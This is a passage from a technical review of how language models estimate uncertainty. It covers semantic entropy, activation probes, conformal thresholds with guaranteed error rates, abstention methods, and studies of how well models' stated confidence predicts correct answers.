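Suppose seven of ten answers give one meaning, two give another and one gives a third. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80. Here are some other ways the ten answers could split:

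| Sizes of the groups | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.30 |

The 7–2–1 split has higher entropy than the even split, although its largest group is bigger. Entropy and sampling agreement can therefore rank questions differently by risk. The main version of the method weights answers by their token probabilities, but the counting version shown here performed about as well and needs only text.

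On average, semantic entropy beat the alternatives, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that treats different wordings as different answers. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures matter less now than the idea. The checker can also group answers wrongly. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", which made a consistent model look unsure.

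Longer replies need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they scored the claim by the entropy of the answers, averaged over its questions. This caught false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

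### Probes for correctness

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict whether its answer is right. To build one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, save its activations, and train the probe to predict which answers were right. Training the probe doesn't change the model, and scoring a new question takes almost no extra computation.

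Liang and colleagues expect activations to hold more information than sampled answers because the model computes its token probabilities from its activations, and the meanings of its answers depend on those probabilities. Each step can lose information but can't add any. In their mathematics example, the sampled answers agreed but were wrong, while the activations still lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. The example comes from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

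*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 against 0.750), the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844), and the two tied for Gemma 3 4B. Many of Qwen's answers, including wrong ones, had entropy near zero, and the probe could still distinguish some of these wrong answers from correct ones.

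The two scores were only moderately correlated, so the researchers combined them with a simple regression. The combined score usually ranked answers better than entropy alone, and it helped most when the system had to keep errors rare. With Ministral on biomedical questions, entropy thresholds couldn't get the error rate among displayed answers below about 15% without withholding nearly all of them, but the combined score could. The gains were less reliable on the hardest medical questions.

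This probe scores the question before the model answers, so every answer gets the same score. Unlike semantic entropy, it also needs labelled examples, which is a disadvantage when nobody has answers for the new questions.

### Errors that every sample repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, these consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Consistent errors will therefore probably make up a larger share of a better model's mistakes.

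The researchers then tested how well several scores separated right answers from each kind of error. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and two datasets:

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

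Semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition, because answers that all agree have the lowest possible entropy. The probe's performance dropped less, though its AUROC on these errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when it was trained on questions from the other dataset.

The last row adds a probe on a second language model, which reads the first model's answer. This works because models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little.

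### Joining written reasoning with hidden signals

Damani and colleagues reported that training a model to state its confidence had advantages over using a separate classifier. Yekun Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Words Fall Short* that such comparisons were unfair because the classifiers had been trained for too long. In their test, a separate confidence estimator's Brier score on unfamiliar datasets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258 as training continued, while its performance on the training questions kept improving.

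Their estimator is a second full-size language model that reads the question and the whole reply, and turns its own final activations into a number between 0 and 1. They also developed a method, IPoET, that trains the two models in turn:

1. With the estimator fixed, the answering model trains on the same kind of reward as RLCR, except that the estimator's confidence replaces the stated one. It can earn more by writing reasoning that makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.
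2. With the answering model fixed, the estimator trains on its new replies, labelled right or wrong.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on HotpotQA.

| Confidence from | AUROC, HotpotQA | Brier score, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | Brier score, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR's stated number | 0.596 | 0.244 | 0.646 | 0.204 |
| Separate estimator | 0.757 | 0.195 | 0.724 | 0.184 |
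| Estimator reading RLCR's replies | 0.753 | 0.201 | 0.719 | 0.207 |
| IPoET | 0.800 | 0.184 | 0.738 | 0.170 |

The estimator's predictions improved with reasoning written for it to evaluate, but not with RLCR's written analysis and stated number. With Llama 3.1 8B, IPoET had a slightly lower AUROC than the plain estimator on other datasets (0.737 against 0.746), so the benefit may not always transfer.

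Using a second 8-billion-parameter model takes a lot of memory, but it doesn't have to be slow. IPoET took 500 seconds for 1,000 questions, compared with 555 for RLCR, because its estimator reads a reply in one pass while RLCR writes out its analysis token by token.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Any of these scores still needs a cut-off. A developer could choose one that gave 10% errors on some test questions, but those questions might have been unusually easy. Conformal and risk-control methods allow for this kind of luck. One common version works like this:

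1. Collect questions with known answers from the same source as the questions the system will face. Record the model's score on each, and whether it was right.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the answers that pass it and the wrong ones among them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only 5% of the time.
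4. Choose the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping this limit at or below the target. If no cut-off qualifies, withhold every answer.

In the earlier hundred-question example, the exact model gets 5 wrong out of the 50 answers it is most sure of. The observed error rate is 10%, but the upper limit is 19.9%, so this cut-off meets a 20% target but not a 15% one. With 50 errors in 500 answers, the limit drops to about 12.5%.

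For a single cut-off fixed in advance, the long-run share of wrong answers among those shown is guaranteed to be no higher than this limit in at least 95% of possible draws of the labelled questions. Trying many cut-offs raises the chance that at least one limit is too low, so the calculation must correct for this, for instance by dividing the 5% by the number of cut-offs. The guarantee covers only the average over all answers shown, so it doesn't bound the risk of any one answer, and errors could be far more common on one topic than on another.

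*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts this kind of guarantee with the weaker one given by conformal risk control, which limits the expected loss. This loss is averaged over possible sets of labelled questions, so a developer with an unlucky set may still exceed the target. For longer replies, *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that removes doubtful claims until the rest of the reply is factual with a guaranteed probability.

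No method can avoid withholding answers if the model is wrong too often. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the target is α, the cheapest way to reach it is to withhold only wrong answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that the share withheld must then be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

The exact model gets 36 of 100 questions wrong, so to reach a 10% error rate among the answers it gives, it must withhold at least 0.26/0.90, or 29%, of its answers. It has to withhold about 50% because it can't pick out its wrong answers perfectly. On Natural Questions, where the models in Kotte's study were wrong 80% of the time, the minimum for the same target is 78%.

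### When new questions differ

The guarantee assumes that new questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A hospital that sets its threshold on cardiology questions has no guarantee for paediatrics. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target, and the system's error rate still exceeded the target in 14.

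*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) addresses this by adjusting the abstention rule as feedback arrives. The method guarantees that the total excess over the target grows more slowly than the number of questions, so it can still miss the target early on. In Kotte's tests, a different updating method cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it failed on the same 14 abrupt changes.

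Unanswerable questions cause a separate problem. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) set one limit on wrong answers and another on answers to questions that have no answer. A single confidence threshold that met both limits kept 12% to 31% of the right answers, and for a 14-billion-parameter model no threshold met both. The proposed remedy is to add a second score for whether the question has an answer.

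*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds search to a system designed to keep its error rate below a chosen target. A judge model decides whether another model's answer is right, and the entropy of its true-or-false verdict measures its uncertainty. If the entropy is above a threshold, the judge reads three web results and tries again. It abstains if the entropy is still above a second threshold. With an error target of 20%, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of Natural Questions answers without search and 82% with it.

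Average error stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of models and datasets. It also did so when the researchers repeated the searches for two datasets three months later, after more than half the pages had changed. However, their main results don't correct for trying many pairs of thresholds, so the formal guarantee doesn't fully apply to them. Strict targets also reduced the number of answers that received a verdict. At a 5% target, no judge gave a verdict on more than 2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to HotpotQA.

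### Certified deferral for small models

A rule outside the model can also use the model's stated confidence as its score. Shen did this for small models that run on private computers and defer doubtful questions to a person. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and Shen used 200 labelled questions both to recalibrate these numbers and to find a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

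Recalibration brought ECE as low as 0.02 but couldn't improve discrimination, and AUROC was only between 0.47 and 0.66. With a 20% error limit, just 3 of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified:

| Model and test | Share answered | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

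No model qualified at 10%, not even Qwen2.5-14B on school science, where it was wrong only 8% of the time. This is partly because there were few labelled questions. If a model gets 16 of 200 wrong, the upper limit on its error rate is already about 12%, before any correction for trying several thresholds. A model can therefore fail certification because the developer has too little evidence, rather than because it is unsafe.

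In one case, Qwen2.5-14B stated 90% confidence in its answer to a legal question about domestic violence. Recalibration lowered this to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred the question, which the model had answered incorrectly. But the threshold is only valid for the test that produced it. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

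### Second Guess

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses a test that needs neither labels nor access to the model's internals. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with "I don't know" added at a random place among the options. The system keeps the answer if the model picks it both times and abstains otherwise.

The tests covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Wrong answers fell from 40.3% of all questions to 20.1%, but the system also withheld correct answers to about 9%. By Chow's rule, that trade is worthwhile for anyone whose threshold for answering is above about 0.32. If a wrong answer loses one point, the net gain is 10.8 points per hundred questions, compared with 7.7 for asking the model to check its own answer.

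The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one set of hard questions, Qwen3 4B switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and to a different ordinary option 21 times. Offering the extra option and accepting the model's choice gained only 2.3 points. This is good evidence for judging a model's uncertainty by its behavior instead of its statements, at least for small models. It is less clear that the words "I don't know" matter, because none of the baselines adds a different option, which might change the models' answers just as much.

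The method did not help Qwen on everyday reasoning questions, where it was already right about 85% of the time. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning, so the gains may be smaller for current models used normally.

### Costs and objections

Semantic entropy requires comparing the sampled answers as well as generating them. If all ten answers differ, grouping them takes 45 comparisons, each in two directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids sampling at run time by training a probe to predict the entropy from the model's activations.

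However, probes can't be used with commercial models that return only text. For such models, *SELFDOUBT* proposes a measure that compares how often doubt and self-checking appear in the model's reasoning. It needs only one reply but, unlike a probe, relies on the model's words.

Sampling may not be a better signal than stated confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between samples initially separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did, across three reasoning models and 17 tasks. Training can also make scores measured outside the model's words less reliable. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned two models on the subjects covered by the test, the models' token probabilities became more extreme and less useful for identifying wrong answers.

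A hidden score also gives the user no explanation. Someone who receives "I don't know" because the entropy was 0.80 can't tell whether the question was ambiguous, the fact was obscure or the threshold was strict. With SaySelf's explanation, the user at least learns which fact is in doubt. Developers could replace the score with the groups of sampled answers, showing, for example, seven answers for one town and two for another. That would help when the samples disagree, but if the model made the same error every time, the user would see ten matching answers out of ten.

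## How well stated confidence predicts correct answers

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes almost no extra work, so outside measures are hard to justify if that number already shows which answers to trust. Training designed for the purpose can improve stated confidence, but someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets whatever ordinary training has produced. Researchers have been measuring how well stated confidence predicts correct answers since 2023, and their results depend heavily on the questions, the prompt and the score they chose.

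### Conflicting results in 2023

Early evidence suggested that training chat models on human feedback made their token probabilities less reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore tried asking for a number instead. They put about 2,800 factual questions to five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2. In one version, the model gave a single guess with a probability. In another, it listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers took the most probable one. These are the calibration errors (ECE):

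| Model and signal | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, agreement among ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| ChatGPT, stated with one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| ChatGPT, stated with four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated with one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated with four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

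Several of these models didn't reveal token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of the most common answer. For those models, stated confidence beat what this report calls sampling agreement, although people often cite the paper as showing that stated confidence beats token confidence.

Stated confidence beat agreement among sampled answers mainly on calibration. The researchers also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they withheld the least confident ones, which depends only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. ChatGPT's single-guess confidence was about level with agreement on this measure, scoring 0.879 against 0.869 on TriviaQA and 0.744 against 0.752 on SciQ. Llama 2 70B's single-guess confidence was clearly worse than agreement on TriviaQA, at 0.793 against 0.865.

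Xiong, Hu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They tested models on eight sets of questions, including school mathematics, counting objects, working out dates and professional law. The models mostly stated between 80% and 100% confidence, usually in multiples of five, which may imitate how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.38 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5.

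One of their results is a real example of the flat model. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on school mathematics, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence did not help identify the wrong answers.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better calibrated than another signal, and it usually was. Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was good enough to rely on, and it wasn't. ChatGPT's errors of 0.234 on SciQ and 0.389 on TruthfulQA point the same way. (Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as an average "(squared)" error, so their figures may not be on the same scale as Xiong's.)

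The choice of questions probably explains why sampling agreement did so much better in the second paper. With GPT-3.5, agreement among five reasoned answers had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. On school mathematics, the figures were 0.93 and 0.55. A model that works through a calculation five times tends to make different mistakes, so its errors show up as disagreement. On trivia questions with short answers, it can easily repeat the same mistake.

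Both teams found that how well stated confidence predicted correct answers depended on the prompt. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for several guesses instead of one reasoned answer, its average ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18 and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. But no prompt was best for every model and dataset.

### Reasoning before reporting

In 2023 studies, step-by-step prompts did little to improve stated confidence. Tian and colleagues saw no improvement in calibration, and Xiong and colleagues found that such prompts made answers more accurate but left the stated numbers at 80% to 100%. Models trained to reason at length do better. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning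 model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The exact count is a little doubtful because the published tables give two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, identical results on every dataset.

More accurate answers don't fully explain the gain from reasoning. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right 57% of the time and the ordinary version 64%. But the reasoning version's stated confidence predicted correctness better, with a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

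To see which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of what R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had written and had it answer again. These are the results on TriviaQA, where its accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%:

| Reasoning the model could read | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
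| Without alternatives and second thoughts | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering other answers and going back over earlier steps helped the model much more than reasoning about its own confidence, which helped only slightly. The benefit of considering other answers fits two earlier results, since SaySelf's explanations and prompts for four guesses also make a model write down alternatives. Removing words like "maybe" made the model state 95% or 65% almost every time. It became overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

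Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave the same R1 model 270 questions on facts and mathematics and varied the length of its reasoning by cutting it short or making it continue. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. Semantic entropy still did slightly better, reaching 0.89 with a similar number of tokens.

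Stating a confidence number after 200 tokens of reasoning takes about as much compute as sampling ten short answers. This weakens the argument that stated confidence takes little compute, although a reasoning model would often write those tokens anyway. Average confidence in wrong answers also stayed too high, falling only to about 80%, compared with about 95% for right answers.

Extra reasoning did not reliably improve calibration when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue after they had finished. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of very hard graduate-level questions, the reasoning models had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.59. Their stated confidence was therefore close to useless for finding errors on the questions whose answers a reader would have the most trouble checking.

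The advantage of reasoning seems to extend to images. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models were often badly calibrated, but that those that reason with images were consistently better calibrated.

### How each stage of training changes confidence

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example replies and further training on human preferences or checkable answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six open models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. With confidence measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the chat models.

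Post-training also worsened the calibration of stated percentages in all six models, raising average ECE from 0.39 to 0.61. Both figures are much higher than they would be for the models' chosen answers alone, because the researchers asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn, three of which are wrong. With this method, a model that always stated 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. Even so, the base models' stated confidence was already far off.

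Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a chat model states higher confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. The difference averaged 18 percentage points compared with putting the same answer in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered ECE by 0.18 without any training. This may explain why one of Xiong and colleagues' more successful prompting methods for GPT-4 was to give the model its answer in a new conversation and ask how likely that answer was to be right.

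Most of the evidence on separate training stages concerns token confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairs of base and chat models on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave a wrong answer with at least 95% token confidence on 0.2% to 0.5% of the questions, and the chat models did so on 2.5% to 9.3%. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Qwen3-8B's confident errors increased 35-fold in one of the paper's tables and 10-fold in another. The chat models were also less accurate, which accounts for part of their higher expected calibration error.

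Huang and colleagues followed this change across the training stages of one family of Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning concentrated probability on fewer tokens, and preference training then widened the gap between the chosen token and the alternatives. When they resampled the chat models' confident errors ten times each, 68% produced the same wrong answer every time. As a result, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for chat models.

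Reinforcement learning on mathematics has a less uniform effect. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du et al., 2026) compares three ways of training copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems: imitating a stronger model's solutions, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects the copy's own attempts token by token. The paper measures confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities are.

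Measured before any reasoning, this signal predicted which problems the original model would solve with an AUROC of 0.59. The AUROC fell to 0.53 after imitation and rose to 0.64 after distillation. After reinforcement learning it was 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident about problems it would fail. Once the reasoning was complete, however, voting among only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered that of the other two trained models by about five percentage points.

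Supervised fine-tuning looks better in some experiments than in others. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that, in a test with Qwen3-4B, confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.81 after reinforcement learning and 0.79 after preference training. It recommends supervised fine-tuning where reliable confidence is essential. But in *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised token confidence for most outputs whether or not their quality had improved, while scores based on consistency moved towards underconfidence. What the training data reward probably matters more than which training stage is used.

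### The same answers, measured differently

Researchers still disagree about whether stated confidence or token confidence is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, showed that the result can depend on the text placed before the answer, which some papers don't report. Five open models answered questions from four datasets using Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and a probability. Kim and Kang then changed only the text before each answer when calculating token confidence, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same.

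After the bare question, average token confidence was 15%. After the prompt that had actually produced the answer, it was 73%. One likely reason is that a model facing a bare question might begin with a full sentence, so a two-word reply gets a low probability even if the model is sure of the fact. These are the averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
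| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the first version of token confidence and worse than the second. The two average ECEs for token confidence are almost equal only because token confidence is too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Within a typical combination, changing the text moved the ECE gap between stated and token confidence by 0.287, while the gap averaged 0.304 with the bare question. The AUROC gap moved by 0.189 and averaged 0.145 with the bare question. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the text clearly changed which signal had the better ECE.

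Most of the shift came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short answer, with no mention of confidence, raised token confidence's average AUROC to about 0.72. The prompt that produced an answer is the relevant one for deciding whether to show it, and token confidence has a modest advantage under that prompt. The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang didn't test commercial models or models that reason before answering.

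A different problem with stated confidence is that models use few distinct values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values on SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative. It stated exactly 95% more than half the time.

Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 85% on another 50, of which 25 are right. A confidence threshold can keep all 100 answers, with 70% accuracy, or only the first 50, with 90% accuracy. A graph of accuracy against the share of answers withheld therefore has only two points, and the researcher has to decide how to join them. A straight line gives 80% accuracy for 75 answers, but no threshold can keep exactly 75, and adding 25 of the less confident answers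 at random would give only about 77% on average. A graph drawn in steps stays at 70% until the model withholds half its answers.

This choice can change which method ranks best. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, sampling agreement, which also takes few values, ranked best or worst depending on how they joined the points. They recommend joining the points with steps.

They also found that they could get more distinct confidence values from the same reply by weighting the digits the model could have written by their token probabilities. In a simplified case, a model might give "95" a probability of 60%, "85" a probability of 30% and "60" a probability of 10%. It would print 95%, but the weighted average is 88.5%. Another answer labelled 95% might average 93%, so the two would no longer be tied. This method raised the area under the graph by 2.3 points over the printed number and needed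 no extra model calls. It requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with a model that returns only text.

### Where the number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or has already assessed the answer by then. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, as it answered trivia questions without written reasoning. They changed the model's activations at particular tokens and measured the effect on its stated confidence.

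The confidence rating depended on activations at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a rating. Adding an activation pattern typical of high confidence there raised the rating, and adding one typical of low confidence lowered it. Doing the same one token later had no effect. When the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged.

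They then blocked the model's access to different parts of the text while it produced its rating. Blocking the question and answer changed the first token of the rating about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed it about 21% of the time. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and look it up later. The effects were partial, so other mechanisms probably contribute too.

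The stored assessment contains information that token confidence doesn't. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Podolak and Verma had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, that a model has no hidden confidence to report and must discover its uncertainty by writing out alternatives. Part of their evidence was that GPT-4o-mini, reading only the R1 model's reasoning, could predict which answers were wrong almost as well as R1's own confidence did (0.84 against 0.85). This shows that the reasoning contains enough information to judge the answer, but R1 may still have had some hidden confidence before writing it. The experiments by Kumaran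 and colleagues are good evidence that Gemma, at least, does have confidence before it writes out any alternatives.

A model's activations can also contain information about whether its answer is correct that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases where stated confidence predicted correctness at near chance, while simple probes of the activations had AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions. If this is common, a weak AUROC for stated confidence could be partly because the model fails to report information it has, which training might fix.

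Other tests suggest that stated confidence depends partly on how familiar an answer looks. Kim and Kang gave models answers that were already written and asked for the probability that each was correct. Stated confidence was 11 percentage points higher for a correct answer in its standard form than in another accepted form. It was only 6 points higher for the correct answer than for a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it was lower. Models also gave slightly higher confidence to their own wrong answers than to another model's, even when nothing in the prompt indicated which model had written them.

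How often a model is overconfident also depends heavily on how it reports its confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories about an object hidden in one of several boxes. Some stories established where the object was, and others left two possibilities. In the second kind, the model should have written "might", replied "I don't know", or given a confidence below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the prompt. It was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it expressed confidence in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

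Researchers found 20 internal features (patterns of activity that a separate tool extracts from the model) that drove words such as "might". Suppressing these features removed all correct expressions of doubt, while suppressing the 20 main features for certainty changed nothing. Certainty therefore seems to be this model's default, which a small set of features has to override. Amplifying the doubt features corrected up to 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 overconfident numbers. In those number cases, the model already gave the token "5" an average probability of 95%, so the amplification was too weak to change the output.

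The comparison puts numeric scores at a slight disadvantage. The model had to give its score without first writing an answer, so some of its fives might mean it was sure the question couldn't be settled. The model was also small and wasn't allowed to reason. Still, a signal of doubt strong enough to change a model's wording may not change its score.

### Current levels of calibration and discrimination

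The figures below measure models' stated confidence in their own answers, without training designed to improve it. They come from Xiong and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues, Kumaran and colleagues, and Kim and Kang.

| Model | Year of study | Questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Eight sets, mostly reasoning | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| GLM-Z1 32B, with reasoning | 2025 | TriviaQA | 0.03 | 0.78 |
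| GLM-Z1 32B, with reasoning | 2025 | NonambigQA | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2026 | TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 2026 | Four sets, average | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Calibration varies widely, even for a single model. GLM-Z1 is almost perfectly calibrated on TriviaQA, where it gets 82% of the questions right, but poorly calibrated on NonambigQA, where it gets 57%. Models tend to state high confidence on all questions, so they look well calibrated on questions they mostly get right and overconfident on harder ones. A reader who doesn't know how hard a question is for the model therefore can't assume that an answer given with 90% confidence has a 90% chance of being right, unless someone has recalibrated the model's stated confidence on similar questions.

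Discrimination varies less in these studies. An AUROC of about 0.7 is enough to decide which answers to check first, but using such a score to remove most errors also removes many right answers. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, filtering with a score whose AUROC was 0.71 removed half the right answers. On very hard expert questions, discrimination falls close to chance.

None of these models is near the current frontier, and newer ones may do considerably better. Average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, while AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.63. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration more in larger models. Sah and colleagues tested recent commercial models, but on predicting whether retrieval would help rather than whether the answer was right.

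## Whether models act on the confidence they state

A model whose stated confidence has an AUROC of about 0.7 could avoid many errors by declining the questions on which it states low confidence. A model can act on its confidence in two senses. Its confidence can influence the decision, so that it abstains more often when it is less sure. It can also follow a stated threshold, answering only above 75% confidence when told to do so. Under that instruction, a model that answers half the time at 60% confidence and every time at 95% acts on its confidence in the first sense but not the second, because it should never answer at 60%.

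### Confidence as a predictor of abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for the first claim. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. In phase 1, the models had to pick an option. The researchers recorded the token confidence of each choice and recalibrated it using another 1,000 questions. They also showed each model its answer and asked it to state its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In phase 2, the models saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. Because both confidence measures came from phase 1, the option to abstain couldn't have affected them.

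Confidence predicted abstention in all four models. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its token confidence predicted which questions it abstained on much better than did their difficulty, their topic and wording, or how closely Wikipedia articles matched them. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence, DeepSeek at 74%, and Gemma at 38%.

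However, GPT-4o's token confidence only weakly predicted whether it abstained, scoring 0.11 on a measure of fit where 1 is a perfect prediction. GPT-4o also chose poorly when to abstain. Its right answers fell from 64% of all questions to 30%, while its wrong answers fell from 36% to 13%. By Chow's rule, that trade is worthwhile only for someone whose confidence threshold for answering is above about 0.6. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

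### Changing confidence from the inside

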